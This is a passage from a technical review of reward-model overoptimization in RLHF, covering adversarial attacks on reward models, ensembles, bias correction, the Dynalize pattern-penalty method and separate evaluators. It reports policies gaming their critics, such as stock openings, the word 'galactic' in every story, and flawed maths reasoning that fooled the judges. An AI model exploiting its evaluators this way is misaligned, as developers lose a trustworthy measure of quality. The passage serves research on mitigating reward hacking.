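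In the experiment with a gold evaluator, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so most of the benefit was stability. A developer who can reliably tell when quality peaks could stop an ordinary run there and save two thirds of the computation. Bukharin and colleagues consider the extra computation justified, and it is easiest to justify when nobody can measure quality well enough to know when to stop.

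Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, get labels from edits that shouldn't improve a reply, such as misspelling words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalize the reward model whenever the edited version scores higher. Before this training, an attacker who had up to 512 steps to edit a rejected reply with simple misspellings and word swaps could make it outscore the preferred one in 93% of cases. After training, the rate was 63%. For attacks that used more natural word replacements, it fell only from 99% to 97%. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another.

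Hardening the reward model had a small but statistically significant effect on policies. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The hardened model's policies also stayed closer to the starting policy, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because doubling the KL penalty with the ordinary reward model made its policy win less often against the untrained model.

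*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step. The policies solve mathematics problems, and the reward model receives the correct answer along with the policy's solution. To train the reward model, a rule-based checker picks a correct solution as the good example, and a language model corrupts it to make the bad one. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

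| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These averages follow from the individual benchmark scores. The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen model with Qwen, which doesn't match them.)

The frozen reward model was 89.4% accurate on a separate test, yet optimizing against it ruined both policies. Updating it prevented the collapse, and its test accuracy stayed near 89.7%, so the updates didn't destabilize it. But the checker alone came within about half a point of the full method, so the learned critic added little here. The method also needs a checker, and developers mostly rely on reward models where they don't have one.

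### Showing the critic more

MVDream largely removed extra faces by processing several views together. A reward model could similarly receive the correct answer, the rest of a conversation, or many replies at once.

Giving the critic the correct answer improves its accuracy. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, five reward models without the answer judged mathematics solutions with 47% to 53% accuracy, while five verifiers with the answer reached 71% to 89%. The verifiers were also built for this task, so the answer may not account for the whole difference. The most accurate verifier is the frozen model in the table above, so having the answer didn't prevent overoptimization.

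Conversations are a closer parallel to multiple views. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter language model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. When the policy wrote one reply at a time, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Because a reward model that receives the policy's earlier replies might give this repetition a lower score, they let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and scored each one together with the conversation so far. Quality on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, still rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

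More input may not help if the critic hasn't learned to use it. MVDream was trained on matching views of the same objects. Baldo and colleagues' reward model was trained on conversations, but few of these may have shown a counsellor repeating the same formula. Cui and colleagues' *OuroReward* experiments had a similar limit, since some objects still had duplicated ears even though the reward models received six views.

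Some faults only exist across many replies. Nothing is wrong with one reply that starts with "Okay", but a counsellor who starts most replies that way is tiresome. Baldo and colleagues address this with Dynalize, which reviews outputs in batches:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 replies to 16 prompts, with their scores.
2. It describes an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour. The pattern has to appear in replies to at least two prompts.
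3. A smaller model checks all later replies for the patterns on the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. Patterns that no longer occur drop off the list.

They tested this on counselling and on writing short stories, with separate benchmarks for quality.

| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: end | Stories: best | Stories: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
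| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One of the counselling benchmark's five parts rates whether replies avoid stock phrases and templates, which is what the penalties target. Dynalize's lead was largest on that part, at 1.14 points, but it also led by 0.19 to 0.35 points on the other four.

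The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reviewing replies together, because no run used a reviewer that received them one at a time. The timing offers some support for that benefit, since replies starting with "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty that named them took effect. It also shows the method's main limit: it can penalize a pattern only after the policy has begun to use it.

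### Correcting known biases

RecDreamer corrects the image model's preference for front views by reweighting each pose. The counterpart for a reward model is to subtract a term b that depends on length or style:

r′(x) = r(x) − b(length of x)

In 3D, the right share of each pose is easy to choose because the cameras circle the object evenly, but nobody knows the right distribution of reply lengths. Suppose every extra 100 words improve a reply by 0.2 on average, and the reward model adds an undeserved 0.3. Its scores then rise by 0.5 per 100 words, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of that is bias. Subtracting all 0.5 would penalize useful detail, and working out how much less to subtract requires an outside measure of quality.

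ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model's architecture to separate length from the rest of the reward. The experiments with DPO showed that correcting for length is not enough to prevent overoptimization.

Baldo and colleagues tried to correct many biases at once. Dynalize had found 20 patterns in the counselling task, from stock openings to problems with content. They built about 15,000 new training pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of these patterns and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 examples and retrained the reward model. Quality again rose and then fell under the new model, and most of the patterns Dynalize then found were different.

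The retraining therefore seems to have removed much of the old bias, but the policy exploited other weaknesses. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so the test revealed neither the improvement nor the remaining problems. The design may also have preserved some errors, because the preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, and the new one could therefore learn any bias that wasn't on the list. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that further rounds would help, with diminishing returns.

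### Combining critics

If several reward models make different mistakes, an output that exploits one of them should score poorly with the others. Suppose three models give an ordinary reply scores of 1, 1 and 1, and a nonsensical one scores of 5, 0 and 0. The nonsensical reply wins if the policy's reward is the average score (1.67 to 1), but loses if the reward is the lowest score (0 to 1) or the average minus the standard deviation (−0.69 to 1). A nonsensical reply that scores 5 with all three models wins under every rule.

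Coste and colleagues tested such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). Wolf and colleagues report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization in experiments modelled on Gao and colleagues', while taking the plain average brought little improvement.

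Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, but some methods need less. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods, in which the reward models share most of a network and differ only in small added parts.

Newer tests have had mixed results. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did nearly as well as pooling the data. In Bukharin and colleagues' trials, Adv-RM did at least as well as two kinds of ensemble.

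The clearest failure comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), in which language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. The reward was the average verdict of four models from different developers, one of them the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The policy had found wrong lines of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

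Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more members may not solve this. If J critics have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² ( 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J )

This equals the variance for J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent critics.

| Correlation between errors | 4 critics are worth | 100 critics are worth |
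|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of critics reduces the error variance no more than averaging two independent ones. If the errors are normally distributed and an optimizer picks the best of K candidates, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the average error. For K = 100 and a standard deviation of 1 for each critic's error, this limit is 3.03 for one critic, 2.40 for four and 2.15 for an unlimited number.

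*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking when the ensemble members come from a common distribution, such as repeated training runs. This need not contradict the table, because averaging over many runs removes chance differences between them but not a bias they share. If every run learns to favour long answers, the average will too.

The members' disagreement can't reveal a shared error either. If they all overrate a reply by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the reply really were 2 points better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Adv-RM relies on disagreement, so it can miss replies that all the reward models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary replies (−0.05), compared with −0.70 for adversarial ones.

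An ensemble's members can differ without their errors being independent. Afrin and Shihab cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), which found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training, but that there are still some failures that every member misses.

In 3D, adding a critic can reintroduce a fault. When Fei and colleagues added Stable Diffusion to MVDream, some extra faces came back, although Stable Diffusion's loss term had only half the weight. In a weighted sum, better texture under one critic can offset a less plausible shape under the other.

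A small amount of ground truth may help more than another fallible judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* also tested a single judge that received the correct answers to some training problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of problems and declined only slightly with 1%. This is surprising, because the model could still earn reward by fooling the judge on the other 99%. The judge was apparently the model being trained, so practice on the verified problems may have improved its judgement too, which wouldn't happen with a frozen critic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) similarly takes part of its reward from a rule-based check, which bias in the judge model can't affect.

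### Keeping an evaluator out of training

Developers can use a separate evaluator to decide when to stop optimizing, although it doesn't prevent overoptimization. The usual warning sign is a critic's score that rises while the separate score falls. Wahi points out that this misses exploits that were present from the start and those that raise the critic's score without changing quality. Average scores can also hide a problem among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of critic and gold scores. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

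The warning is useful only if the evaluator doesn't share the critic's errors. Bukharin and colleagues' work tests this directly, because people and two language models judged its attacks on the same reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the adversarial reply was worse than an ordinary one.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
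| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B missed most of the attacks on the one reward model built from Llama, but judged attacks on the other reward models much as people did. A weakness shared by the Llama family would explain this, though this is only one case. Anyone using Llama 405B as the separate evaluator for the Llama-based reward model would have concluded that it was fairly robust.

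Using an evaluator that was trained differently isn't always enough to expose flaws. With Dream Fields, removing the colour exposed more of them than changing the version of CLIP did. An evaluator given different input can therefore be more useful than another model of the same kind. For a language model, that could mean running the code in a reply or reading a hundred replies side by side.

Afrin and Shihab show that a second evaluator makes it possible to estimate the variance of a critic's error. Let the critic's score be q + e, where q is true quality and e is the critic's error, and let two evaluators give q + η₁ and q + η₂. Subtracting each evaluator's score from the critic's leaves e − η₁ and e − η₂. If all the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the average product of these two differences is the variance of e, because the other terms average to zero. With only one evaluator,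 that evaluator's own errors inflate the estimate because they can't be distinguished from the critic's. They consider the method most credible when the evaluators work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a language model.

An evaluator also loses some independence when developers use it to choose between checkpoints, because they then tend to pick one that it overrates. The "best" scores in the Dynalize table have this problem because the checkpoint was chosen by its score on the same benchmark. The averages at the end of training don't have this problem, and they show a larger advantage for Dynalize.

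### Training on real examples instead

Generators trained on 3D data do not search for high-scoring objects. In 2024, Fei and colleagues still considered these generators the weaker approach, partly because score distillation handled complex prompts better. But larger models trained on 3D data have since overtaken score distillation for ordinary objects.

Language-model developers already use this option. They usually start with supervised training on good replies, then move to reinforcement learning. They add the second stage partly because choosing the better of two replies is easier than writing an excellent one. A policy trained on examples can match their quality, but going beyond it requires some way of recognizing a better reply.

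When a task has checkable answers, one compromise is to continue reinforcement learning but replace the learned critic with a rule. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training with a rule-based checker raised accuracy, while training with the frozen reward model made it collapse. Rule-based checkers can also be wrong, however. In a separate test, 96% of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions. It often rejected the others because it couldn't extract an answer written in an unusual format.

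A rule also rewards only what its labels cover. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained one policy with a reward for matching known answers to reading-comprehension questions, and another with an extra reward when a language model judged that the passage supported the answer. The extra reward lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because of one of the eight datasets. But it raised the score from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its own knowledge.

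Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models remain valuable in counselling and fiction, where there are no correct answers to check against, because they capture qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Developers of 3D generators need such models again once they want objects better than those in the training data, as when Cui and colleagues tuned TRELLIS against reward models.
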